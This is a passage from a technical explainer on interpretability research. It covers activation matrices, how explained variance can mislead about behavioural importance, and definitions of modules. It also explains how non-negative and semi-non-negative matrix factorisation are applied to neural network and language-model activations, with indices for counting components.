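# Measuring modularity and low-dimensional structure in neural network activations

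## Activations, components and modules

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, also called neurons. A unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, and nobody decides what any particular unit should respond to.

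Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. One approach is to record the network's activations on many inputs and look for a few recurring patterns that together reproduce them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early example from 1991. Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the internal states of a small network and followed those states as the network read a sentence word by word.

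Whether the number of patterns indicates how well the network is organised depends on what the patterns are and what the network has to do. A very small example shows why.

### A small activation matrix

Take a toy network that looks at drawings made of horizontal and vertical strokes. One of its layers has four units, and each unit receives two numbers: the count *h* of horizontal strokes and the count *v* of vertical ones. Unit 1 computes 2*h*, unit 2 computes *h*, unit 3 computes 3*v* and unit 4 computes *h* + *v*. Four drawings then give these activations:

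| Drawing | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One horizontal stroke | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One vertical stroke | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| One of each | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Two horizontal, one vertical | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

This table is an activation matrix, written A. Each row contains the activations of every unit in the layer for one input drawing, and each column contains one unit's activations across all the drawings.

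Real matrices have the same form but are much larger. For a language model, a row usually stands for one position in a text. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, sampled 20,000 positions from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer outputs 768 numbers per position, so one layer's matrix has more than 15 million entries. Neuroscientists build the same kind of matrix from brain scans. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025), the rows are images that people looked at and the columns are voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can resolve.

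The matrix depends on the inputs as well as the network. If all four drawings had contained only horizontal strokes, unit 3 would have stayed at zero, and the table would not have shown that the layer can respond to vertical strokes.

### Components, rank and variance

Every row of the toy matrix is a weighted sum of two patterns. One is (2, 1, 0, 1), the layer's response to a horizontal stroke, and the other is (0, 0, 3, 1), its response to a vertical stroke. The last row is twice the horizontal pattern plus the vertical pattern: 2 × (2, 1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 0, 3, 1) = (4, 2, 3, 3). A component is a pattern like these, which combines with others to rebuild the matrix.

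In matrix notation, A = WH. Each row of H is a component, and each row of W lists how much each component contributes to the activations for one input. Methods place different constraints on W and H. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both, so components can be added but not subtracted. Without this restriction, other pairs of patterns can rebuild the same table. For example, the second and third rows of A could serve as the components, because the first row is the third minus the second.

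The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of components that can rebuild it exactly, if the components may contain negative numbers. The toy matrix has four columns but rank 2, because unit 1 is always twice unit 2, and unit 4 is always unit 2 plus a third of unit 3. Ten components for the GPT-2 table would take about 208,000 numbers, compared with 15 million for the full table.

A small set of components would not reproduce the table of activations exactly. Activations in a real network contain many small variations, so the table's exact rank is usually as high as its size permits. Researchers therefore use an approximation, and most judge it by variance. The variance of a unit is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean, and the variance of the layer is the sum over its units. A set of components "explains 90% of the variance" if its mean squared error, summed over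 units, is a tenth of the layer's variance.

Variance measures how widely a unit's activity swings, which can be a misleading guide to how much information the unit carries. In the toy matrix, unit 1 has a variance of 2 and unit 2 a variance of 0.5, but only because unit 1's activity is on a larger scale. Both units carry exactly the same information about the drawing.

### Three questions about components

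Discussions of low-dimensional activity often conflate three questions: how many components the activity has, whether those components are separate from one another, and whether the network's output depends on them. Answering one does not answer the other two.

The matrix's rank does not determine whether the units handle the two kinds of stroke separately. If the four units instead computed *h* + *v*, 2*h* + *v*, *h* + 2*v* and 3*h* + *v*, the rank would still be 2, but every unit would mix the two kinds. In the original layer, three of the four units each dealt with only one kind.

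Trained networks can differ in a similar way. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a network with built-in modules to an undivided one as each learns one task, then another, then the first again. Under one training regime, both networks ended up with low-dimensional activity, but activity for dissimilar tasks moved in distinct directions in the modular network and stayed intertwined in the undivided one. This comparison relies on inspecting three-dimensional plots, so it is suggestive rather than precise, but it does show a difference between the networks that counting dimensions would not reveal.

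Dependence of the output is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose the toy layer has a fifth unit, with activation 0.1 when the drawing is red and 0 otherwise, and the first and third drawings are red. The rank rises to 3, but the new unit contributes only 0.0025 to a total variance of about 4.88, or roughly 0.05%. Two stroke components, with the fifth unit fixed at its average, would explain 99.95% of the variance and lose the colour completely. If the next layer multiplies the fifth unit's activation by a large weight and outputs the colour, half of what the network does could depend on the unit that the two components omit.

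A network can compute two features equally well while one accounts for much more of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of their input at once. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) works through one case, a network that reports an easy feature, which is a linear function of the input, and a hard one, which is highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every held-out example, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading principal components separated the inputs neatly by the easy feature and showed no clear trace of the hard one. Part of the reason is that features learned earlier take up more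 of the variance, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

Treating small components as equal to large ones does not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of the layer in this simple network must be irrelevant to behaviour, because the output has only two dimensions. Some low-variance activity matters a great deal, but most of it does not matter at all, and we cannot tell which from the matrix alone.

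Language models show the mismatch on a larger scale. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, Quemy found that two directions hold 90% of the variance, but keeping next-word prediction nearly intact took about 83% of the layer's 768 dimensions. This was the best compression Quemy could build, so a better method might need fewer dimensions. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reduced the activations in the middle of GPT-2 to eight directions that kept about 95% of the variance. This raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, from 47 to 3,441. Both are single-author preprints, but their different methods gave compatible results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews other measurements of this kind and concludes that explained variance and effect on behaviour have to be measured separately.

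### What makes something a module

A module is a set of units, or a subspace of activity, that serves one function and that a researcher can disable without harming other functions. A subspace here means all the activity patterns that a chosen set of components can form. This definition is stricter than the common practice of grouping units that are active on the same inputs.

The activations of units 1 and 2 in the toy layer rise and fall together perfectly, so any method that groups units by shared activity will put them in the same group. But the next layer might use unit 1 to count horizontal strokes, and units 2 and 3 together to detect corners. Disabling unit 1 would then ruin the stroke count without affecting corner detection, so units 1 and 2 would belong to different modules. Units can also belong to the same module without being active together. For example, a network that has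 to find arrows needs both a unit for left-pointing arrows and a unit for right-pointing arrows, but the two may never be active on the same drawing.

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested how much this distinction matters in trained networks. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They then grouped the units of each hidden layer in eight ways, four based on how inputs drive the units and four based on how the units affect the output or the error. Groupings of the same kind mostly agreed on which units belonged together, but there was little agreement between the two kinds.

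Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, sharply raised the standard modularity score. It did so by turning units into near-copies of one another, which they acknowledge has little to do with what most people mean by a module. The networks were simple, and digit recognition may not divide into natural parts, but the result is a good reason to distrust any claim of modularity that rests on shared activity alone. Lange and colleagues consider the exact definition of a module an open question.

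A module can be a subspace of activation space rather than a set of units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that researchers have conflated the claim that individual neurons are not specialised with the claim that the computation is not modular. In the mixed version of the toy layer, no unit is specialised, yet subtracting the first unit's activation from the second's gives *h* exactly, and subtracting it from the third's gives *v*. The two functions can therefore be separated along directions that do not line up with single units. Saha and colleagues looked for such subspaces in networks trained on several cognitive tasks and tested each one by disabling it. In some of these networks, disabling a subspace harmed one task and largely spared another, although disabling chosen units had not had this selective effect.

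### Efficient or impoverished

A network may have a low component count because it is efficient and does many things by recombining a few parts, or because its computation is impoverished and has lost or merged distinctions that the tasks need.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) describe efficient reuse in networks that were each trained on 15 related tasks. One task required the network to remember a direction and respond in it after a delay, and another required a response in the opposite direction. The networks used the same ring of stable states to hold the remembered direction in both tasks. They suspected that this sharing occurred because the networks were too small, so they trained networks almost ten times larger, with no noise, and found the same sharing. A motif of this sort is a pattern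 of change over time, not a component in the sense above, but reusing it similarly means that the network does not form a new mechanism for every task.

A layer that has lost information its task requires can look the same as an economical layer that never needed that information. If the colour unit in the toy layer goes dead, a red horizontal stroke and a blue one produce the same row of A, so no later layer that reads only this one can tell them apart. The four remaining columns exactly match those of a network that never had to deal with colour. No calculation on A alone can distinguish the two networks, because the difference lies in their tasks.

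Machine-learning researchers use a related term, dimensional collapse. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) defines it as a network's activity being confined to a smaller subspace than the layer allows, and distinguishes it from complete collapse, in which every input maps to the same point. Dimensional collapse is a property of the activation matrix, and it is a deficiency only if the missing directions carried something the tasks require.

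Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, followed 4,084 small networks through training and found that low rank was harmless in some runs and ruinous in others. They mainly measured stable rank, a continuous version of rank that falls to 1 when the activations lie along a single direction. Runs that stayed at low rank, averaging 1.17, met a strict standard of success 41% of the time, against 35% for runs that stayed at high rank. This is not a reason to prefer low rank, because after adjustment for architecture, optimiser and other settings, the low-rank runs had less than a third of the odds of success of the high-rank runs. Runs that stayed at rank one throughout succeeded only 0.9% of the time. Stable rank alone could not distinguish these runs from the other low-rank runs, so Gowda and Mittal used a second measure to separate them.

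Severe collapse can also persist. In *Force without transmission* (2026), none of eight collapsed networks recovered during 4,000 further training steps, nor did any of the ten in a replication. Adding terms to the training objective that opposed the collapse did not repair the networks.

A short list of components is attractive for interpretability because a person can study ten patterns but not 15 million numbers. The list is useful only if it describes what the network does. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a feature, the unit of explanation in much of the field. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. The two stroke components of the toy network meet that standard for strokes. However, someone who relied on them to check whether the five-unit network uses colour would wrongly conclude that it does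 not, even though the components explain 99.95% of the variance.

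## How non-negative matrix factorisation is applied to a network

The components of the toy layer were easy to see because each unit followed a simple formula. With a trained network, a researcher has only the activation matrix A and must estimate the components from it. NMF does this by searching for non-negative matrices W and H whose product is as close as possible to A.

### Building the matrix

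The researcher picks a layer and a set of inputs, runs the network on them and records the activations. In a network that processes images, a convolutional layer applies the same units at every position of a grid laid over the image, so one image produces many sets of activations. Each position usually gets its own row in the matrix. If the grid is 14 by 14 and the layer has 512 units, one image fills 196 rows of 512 entries each, and a hundred images fill 19,600 rows. The factorisation does not take into account which rows came from neighbouring positions or from the same image. In language models, each row holds the activations for one token, which is a word or part of a word.

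These matrices can become too large to handle, so researchers often keep only a sample of the rows. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) kept two randomly chosen positions from each training image when they compared eleven ways of decomposing the final layer of DINOv2, an image network.

The researcher also has to choose *k*, the number of components, before the factorisation begins. Nothing in the algorithm adjusts *k* afterwards.

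### The objective and the update rules

If A has *n* rows and *m* columns, W has *n* rows and *k* columns, and H has *k* rows and *m* columns. NMF minimises the squared error

‖A − WH‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)²

on the condition that no entry of W or H is negative. No general formula gives the answer directly. As *Non-negative matrix factorization using the R package nnmf* (2026) points out, the objective is not convex in W and H together, so an algorithm that always moves downhill can stop at a solution that is not the best one. The problem becomes convex if one of the two tables stays fixed, and most algorithms therefore improve H and W in turn.

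The best-known algorithm uses the multiplicative updates that Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made popular:

H ← H × (WᵀA) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (AHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The symbol ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The × and / signs multiply and divide entry by entry, and symbols written side by side mean matrix multiplication.

These rules are a form of gradient descent. The slope of the error with respect to H is 2(WᵀWH − WᵀA), and gradient descent subtracts some multiple of this slope from H. If the multiple for each entry is that entry of H divided by twice the matching entry of WᵀWH, the update simplifies to the first rule. The fraction in the rule compares the data with the current reconstruction, so an entry grows when the reconstruction is too small, because the fraction is above 1, and shrinks when it is too large. Neither rule increases the error. *Audible Networks* (2025), which applies the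 same idea to sound, explains that the factors stay non-negative because multiplying numbers that are zero or positive can never produce a negative one.

### One update by hand

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (2, 1) on one input and (1, 2) on another:

A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

With *k* = 1, W is a column of two numbers and H is a row of two numbers. If all four numbers start at 1, the reconstruction WH is 1 everywhere. It is 1 too low at both of the 2s, so the squared error is 2.

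The update to H starts with WᵀA, which adds up each column of A and gives (3, 3). WᵀW is 2, so WᵀWH is (2, 2). The update therefore multiplies each entry of H by 3/2, and H becomes (1.5, 1.5). Every entry of the reconstruction is now 1.5, which differs from the matching entry of A by 0.5, so the squared error over the four entries is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The squares of the entries of A add up to 10, so the update raises the variance accounted for (VAF) from 80% to 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

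Updating W changes nothing, because AHᵀ and WHHᵀ both equal (4.5, 4.5), so the algorithm has finished after one step. No single component, even one with negative entries, can capture more than 90% of this matrix. But the reconstruction is the same for both inputs, so the missing 10% contains everything that distinguishes them.

Two components can rebuild A exactly. For example, H can contain the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with W equal to A. Starting values of all ones would never lead to this solution, because two identical components receive identical updates and remain identical, so the fit would stay at 90%. Researchers therefore start from random numbers or from a rough solution. *FACE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers, takes its starting values from a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA. Starting values of exactly zero are a problem because multiplication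 leaves them at zero. The starting values can also affect which components result, since a matrix often has several equally good factorisations.

### Reading the components

To interpret a component, researchers usually look at the inputs with the largest values in its column of W. For images, they can reshape the column into the original grids and overlay each grid on its image as a heat map.

The numbers in W have no natural scale. Doubling a row of H and halving the matching column of W leaves the product unchanged, so values in different columns of W can't be compared directly. Algorithms commonly fix the scale by normalising W or H. To describe a new input using existing components, the researcher keeps H fixed and solves only for the new row of W.

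A close fit to the activations does not by itself preserve a network's behaviour, so *FACE* adds a term to the NMF objective that keeps the classifier's predictions on the reconstructed activations close to its original predictions.

### Why non-negativity suits some layers

Many networks use rectified units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The activations of a layer of these units therefore form a matrix with no negative entries. A zero often means that whatever the unit responds to is absent.

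Without the non-negativity condition, the best two components for the small matrix above are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first input is 1.5 times (1, 1) plus 0.5 times (1, −1), and the second is 1.5 times (1, 1) minus 0.5 times (1, −1). The pattern (1, −1) is a contrast between the inputs, and the layer could not produce it because a rectified unit cannot have an activation of −1. NMF can only use patterns that have the same form as real activity in the layer.

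Non-negativity also favours components that resemble parts. If a component includes a unit that is silent on some input, using the component on that input adds activity to that unit that no other component can remove. A component is therefore most useful if all of its units tend to be active together. Lee and Seung demonstrated this in 1999 by applying NMF to photographs of faces, which produced components that looked like eyes, noses and mouths.

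This is only a tendency. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) split the small matrix into parts, but (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are just the two original inputs, also give an exact NMF.

### Signed activations and semi-NMF

Plain NMF does not suit layers whose activations can be negative, because the closest it can come to a negative value is zero. Such layers are common in language models, whose hidden units often use smoother functions than the rectifier. Many models also use gating, which multiplies two sets of numbers together inside a layer. Both can produce negative activations.

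One workaround for negative values is to change the matrix before factorising it. *LILA* (2026), a method for shrinking language models, applies NMF to a layer's weights instead of its activations, but weights can also be negative. One version uses their absolute values. Another puts the positive and negative parts into separate columns, which loses no information but doubles the width of the matrix. If activations were split this way, the factorisation would treat one unit's positive and negative activity as if they belonged to two units.

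Semi-NMF instead allows negative numbers in the components, H, but not in the amounts, W. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF because the representations it studies contain both positive and negative values. The paper also shows that PCA, NMF, semi-NMF and *k*-means clustering are closely related, since they all approximate a matrix by a product of two smaller ones under different conditions. For instance, PCA requires orthogonal components, and *k*-means requires each input to use exactly one component.

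The conditions affect how many components a matrix needs. Changing two signs in the earlier example gives A = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], and the best possible VAF is then as follows:

| Method | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| No sign condition | 90% | 100% |
| Semi-NMF | 50% | 100% |
| NMF | 40% | 80% |

If components can be used in negative amounts, the single pattern (1, −1) covers most of both inputs, with a positive amount for the first and a negative amount for the second. Semi-NMF allows only non-negative amounts, so it needs a second component for the opposite pattern. A semi-NMF with 100 components is therefore not directly comparable to a PCA with 100.

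The semi-NMF algorithm that Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan published in 2010 also updates H and W in turn:

H ← (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀA

W ← W × √( ([AHᵀ]⁺ + W[HHᵀ]⁻) / ([AHᵀ]⁻ + W[HHᵀ]⁺) )

The update for H is ordinary linear regression, since the entries of H can have any sign. In the update for W, [X]⁺ keeps the positive entries of X and sets the others to zero, while [X]⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the others to zero. All the numbers under the square root are non-negative, so W stays non-negative. If A and H have no negative entries, the fraction is the same as in plain NMF, and the square root only makes the steps smaller.

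The argument that non-negativity produces parts is weaker here because components can still cancel each other out. Each input uses only non-negative amounts of the components, but one component can have a positive value for a unit where another has a negative value.

### Early uses

Researchers applied NMF to networks well before the recent work on language models. In deep feature factorisation, which Edo Collins, Radhakrishna Achanta and Sabine Süsstrunk introduced in 2018, the rows of the matrix come from every position in a group of related images. The resulting heat maps mark matching regions across the group, such as the same part of an animal's body in each picture.

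Other early work factorised tables of effects instead of activations. Watanabe and colleagues described each hidden unit by its relation to the network's inputs and outputs, and used NMF to divide the network's task into a few smaller ones. Besserve and colleagues intervened on groups of units in image-generating networks, measured which areas of the image changed, and applied NMF to these influence maps to find groups with similar effects. Lange and colleagues found that groupings based on effects often disagree with groupings based on activity, so a module from an influence map may not match any component of the activation matrix.

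### Semi-NMF on language models

The most detailed study of this kind on language models is *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025). It applies semi-NMF to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, three fairly small models with public weights.

Each layer of such a model contains a block called an MLP. One weight matrix turns the block's input into the activations of several thousand hidden units, and a second turns those activations into an update to the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and add to. Shafran and colleagues factorised the hidden activations, so each component is a weighted group of units. Multiplying a component by the second weight matrix gives the direction in which that group changes the residual stream.

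GPT-4o-mini wrote the small data set of 200 sentences, ten about each of 20 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features in language models. The tokens of these sentences supplied the rows of the matrix, which was factorised with *k* set to 100, 200, 300 and 400.

Shafran and colleagues also added a sparsity step to the algorithm. After each update of H, they kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each component, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. This leaves about 92 of the 9,216 hidden units per component in Gemma's MLP layers. They kept 5% for GPT-2 Small, which has smaller layers. They describe 1% as the best setting for Llama, but their results are less clear. Keeping 1% gave the highest steering score at all five layers they tested, while keeping 10% gave a slightly higher detection score at four of six. Most of these differences are small compared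 with the spread between components.

#### The detection test

The detection test checks whether a component responds to the concept it seems to represent. GPT-4o-mini first described each component from the inputs that used it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the component and the layer's activations at every token, and kept the highest value. The detection score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the fitting sentences to the average for the neutral ones. A score above zero means the component matches sentences about its concept better, on average, than neutral ones.

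Over 75% of the components scored above zero across the layers and models, but a component unrelated to its description would do so about half the time by chance. The sizes of the scores are more informative and vary widely. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithms are natural, these correspond to typical ratios of about 20 and 1.6.

Shafran and colleagues compared these results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common tool for finding features in language models. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a list of features. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used for MLP layers, the amounts of the features for an activation vector x are c = ReLU(Mₑx + b), and the reconstruction is M_dᵀc. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the amounts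 cannot be negative, but the feature directions can have negative entries, as in semi-NMF. The main difference is that an SAE learns a fixed formula for calculating the amounts, whereas semi-NMF fits them separately for each input. SAEs also usually have many more features than the layer has units.

Semi-NMF generally matched or exceeded large public SAEs on detection. It also did better than SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained with 100 features on the same 200 sentences. However, they report that the small data set made SAE training unstable and that many features never activated when they increased sparsity. This second comparison is good evidence that semi-NMF works better with very little data, but we can't infer from it which method would do better with a lot.

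#### The steering test

The steering test measures whether a component can change what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the opening "I think that" and amplified one component while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths in both the positive and negative directions and generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept and on how fluent they were. The main result is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. For each component, they used the best combination of strength and direction.

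The comparison also included a supervised method, difference-in-means. The researcher chooses a concept in advance, collects sentences with and without it, and subtracts one set's average activation from the other's. Each set contained 72 sentences. Semi-NMF needs no labels, yet its components beat the SAEs at every layer and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means.

Semi-NMF's absolute scores were modest. In Llama, its average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. The test was also easier in later layers because, for every method, the description of a direction there came from the words it most strongly promoted or suppressed. A good score in those layers therefore partly confirms that the description was accurate. A language model wrote the descriptions and judged the results, although its ratings agreed well with human ratings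 on a sample of 50 (a rank correlation of 0.8).

#### Components that share units

Components can share units. Shafran and colleagues found a component for each day of the week, and the seven overlapped heavily. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the units common to all seven raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units that belonged only to one day's component raised the score of that day's name by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of nearly all the others.

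Under a strict definition of a module, the shared units and the units exclusive to Tuesday are better candidates than the seven components. But the experiment amplified units rather than disabling them, so it does not show that the model could lose one day and keep the rest.

### Work since the 2025 study

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, used semi-NMF to remove knowledge of 18 concepts, such as baseball and Harry Potter, from versions of Gemma and Llama. For each concept, they factorised the MLP activations on 300 sentences about it and 300 unrelated ones. They selected the components that were at least twice as active on the concept's sentences as on the unrelated ones, had a language model check that these components fitted the concept, and edited the weights to remove the corresponding directions.

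The edits had a clear effect, but other methods had a larger one. After the edits, both models still answered about 44% of multiple-choice questions about the concept correctly, where guessing would give 25%. CRISP, a method based on SAE features, lowered accuracy to 33% in Gemma and 37% in Llama. RMU, which pushes the model's activations on the concept towards random values, lowered it to 43% and 23%. Semi-NMF did better when Suslik and colleagues combined it with a second factorisation of the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. This lowered accuracy to 38% in Gemma and 29% in Llama. The combination was also harder to undo, as retraining on related text brought Llama's accuracy back up to only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods.

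Selecting components by their activating text gave an average of 28 components per concept in Gemma and 90 in Llama, counted across all layers. The number of components in a model is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts it has.

Bağcı and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to semi-NMF. Language models judged how coherent each component's top images were, and ranked semi-NMF first out of twelve, ahead of every SAE. But its reconstruction explained only 57% of the variance, and replacing the original activations with the reconstruction reduced image classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%. PCA explained 84% of the variance with one component for every four dimensions of the layer, while semi-NMF used eight components for every dimension.

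With that many components, semi-NMF could in principle rebuild the activations perfectly, with one component for the positive side of each dimension and another for the negative side. The poor fit must therefore come from how the algorithm ran, not from the sign condition. Bağcı and colleagues also list semi-NMF as unstable, meaning that repeated runs give different components. Shafran and colleagues call it robust because three ways of choosing the starting values gave similar detection and steering scores. Both can be right, since different sets of components can score equally well.

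Semi-NMF can also be used to compare two versions of a network. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) compares a robot-control model before and after fine-tuning. The paper stacks both versions' activations for the same 60 instructions into one matrix of 120 rows and fits 12 components. Both versions share H, so any change in how much they use a component appears directly in W. With two separate factorisations, the researcher would have to work out which components matched.

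Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the 2025 study, question in *From Directions to Regions* whether single directions are the right thing to look for. They argue that some concepts spread over several directions, and that methods which list directions one by one do not show which of them belong together. They instead divide activation space into regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations, far more data than the 200 sentences used in the 2025 study. Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the model better than SAE features did in most settings.

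### The number of components is a setting

None of these studies determined how many components a layer has. Shafran, Geiger and Geva set the number of components, *k*, to 100, 200, 300 and 400, and left larger values for later work. Detection scores generally improved as *k* increased, but fell in layer 12 of Gemma. They suggest, plausibly, that *k* may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer, but they did not test this. The scores could also have fallen because the algorithm found a poorer solution.

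They also showed that one set of activations can support several levels of detail. After factorising the activations into 400 components, they factorised those components into 200, then 100, then 50, and narrow components merged into broader ones. In a similar analysis of sentences about time, components for individual days combined into components for parts of the week and then into one for days in general. Factorisations with 400 and 50 components can both reasonably describe the same layer, so the number of components can't be treated as a property of the network without a rule for deciding when to stop.

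## How the number of components is counted

NMF can reproduce any non-negative activation matrix exactly if it has as many components as the layer has units, because each unit can have its own component. Fewer components usually leave some error, and the researcher has to decide how much to accept. Several indices turn that decision into a component count. Different indices can rank the same two layers in opposite orders, and all of them depend on how the researcher collected and prepared the data.

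### Variance accounted for

The variance accounted for (VAF) compares the squared reconstruction error with the squared size of the data:

VAF = 1 − ‖A − WH‖² / ‖A‖²

VAF1 is the variance accounted for (VAF) by a single component. For the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] from the worked example, it is 90%. A high VAF1 means that one pattern, scaled up or down for each input, reproduces most of the matrix. Researchers who study human movement often use VAF1 and have treated a high value as a sign of impaired control.

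Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into one-component pieces, each with a singular value σ that measures its strength. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain that keeping the *r* pieces with the largest singular values gives the smallest squared error possible with *r* components. The highest possible VAF with *r* components is therefore the sum of the *r* largest values of σ² divided by the sum of all of them. NMF can match this VAF but not exceed it, so it needs at least as many components as SVD to reach the same VAF.

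When A has no negative entries, the two methods give the same result for one component, because the best single pattern can always be written without negative entries. VAF1 therefore depends only on the matrix, while the VAF of an NMF with more components can also depend on the starting values.

### Thresholds

To turn VAF into a count, researchers usually take the smallest number of components that reaches a threshold such as 90% or 95%. Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, object that the threshold is an arbitrary parameter. Changing it can greatly change the count. Suppose one component holds 88% of the variance and 120 others hold 0.1% each. An 85% threshold gives one component, a 90% threshold gives 21 and a 95% threshold gives 71.

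A fixed threshold can also undercount when many components matter equally. If ten directions each hold 10% of the variance, a 90% threshold counts only nine. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) expected this problem in networks that sort texts into *N* classes, so they also tried a threshold of *N*/(*N* + 1), which rises with *N*.

### Participation ratio and entropy

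Two other indices need no threshold. Both start from PCA, which gives the variance λ along each principal component. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the full list of them is the spectrum. Dividing each λ by their sum gives the variance shares *p*. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = 1 / Σp²

and the entropy measure, which Janik and Witaszczyk call the effective dimension, is

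D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If *k* components hold equal shares of the variance and the rest hold none, both formulas give *k*. When the shares are unequal, the formulas give different answers. In an invented example, layer X has one component with half the variance and five with a tenth each, while layer Y has four components with a quarter each.

| Index | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component (VAF1 if the data are centred) | 50% | 25% |
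| Components needed for 90% | 5 | 4 |
| Components needed for 95% | 6 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 | 4 |
| Entropy measure | 4.5 | 4 |

For layer X, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.3, so the participation ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The entropy is 0.35 + 5 × 0.23 = 1.50, so the entropy measure is exp(1.50), or about 4.5. The measures also rank the layers differently. X is the lower-dimensional layer according to VAF1 and the participation ratio, but the higher-dimensional one according to both thresholds and the entropy measure.

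The indices differ because they give small components different weights. The participation ratio squares each component's share of the variance, so a share of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 and the result depends mostly on the largest components. Rank counts every component with any variance equally. All these measures are cases of one formula, (Σp^q)^(1/(1−q)), where p is a component's share of the variance and the best choice of *q* depends on the purpose. For layer X, the formula gives the rank, 6, at *q* = 0, approaches the entropy measure, 4.5, as *q* approaches 1, and gives the participation ratio, 3.3, at *q* = 2. As *q* grows without limit, the result approaches 2, which is one divided by the largest share.

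The participation ratio can be calculated from different quantities. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, apply it to the variances of hidden activations, which are proportional to squared singular values. For one matrix of regression weights, they use the singular values instead because this gives a simpler expression. Using singular values instead of variances would raise the result for layer X from 3.3 to 5.2. Ratzon and Barak compared four measures on their weight matrix and found that all four fell over the range they analysed, so the trend was robust to the choice of measure. But participation ratios from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated from the same quantities.

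One way to test the indices is to apply them to a network whose dimension can be predicted from theory. Aitken and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state, on an artificial language. Each of *N* classes had its own evidence word, and a text belonged to the class whose word appeared most often. A network needs only the relative counts of these words, which amount to *N* − 1 numbers, so its activations should have *N* − 1 dimensions. For two to ten classes, the 95% threshold and the participation ratio matched this prediction best among the measures they tried.

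This test was easy for those two indices because theory predicts that the states fill a regular shape, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four, with equal variance in every direction. When the variance is equal, the 95% threshold, the participation ratio and the entropy measure all give *N* − 1 components for *N* classes, up to *N* = 20. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the indices work on uneven spectra like layer X's.

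### Centring

PCA normally works on centred data, from which the researcher has subtracted each unit's mean. NMF normally works on the raw activations, because subtracting the means would create negative numbers. This difference can greatly change the result.

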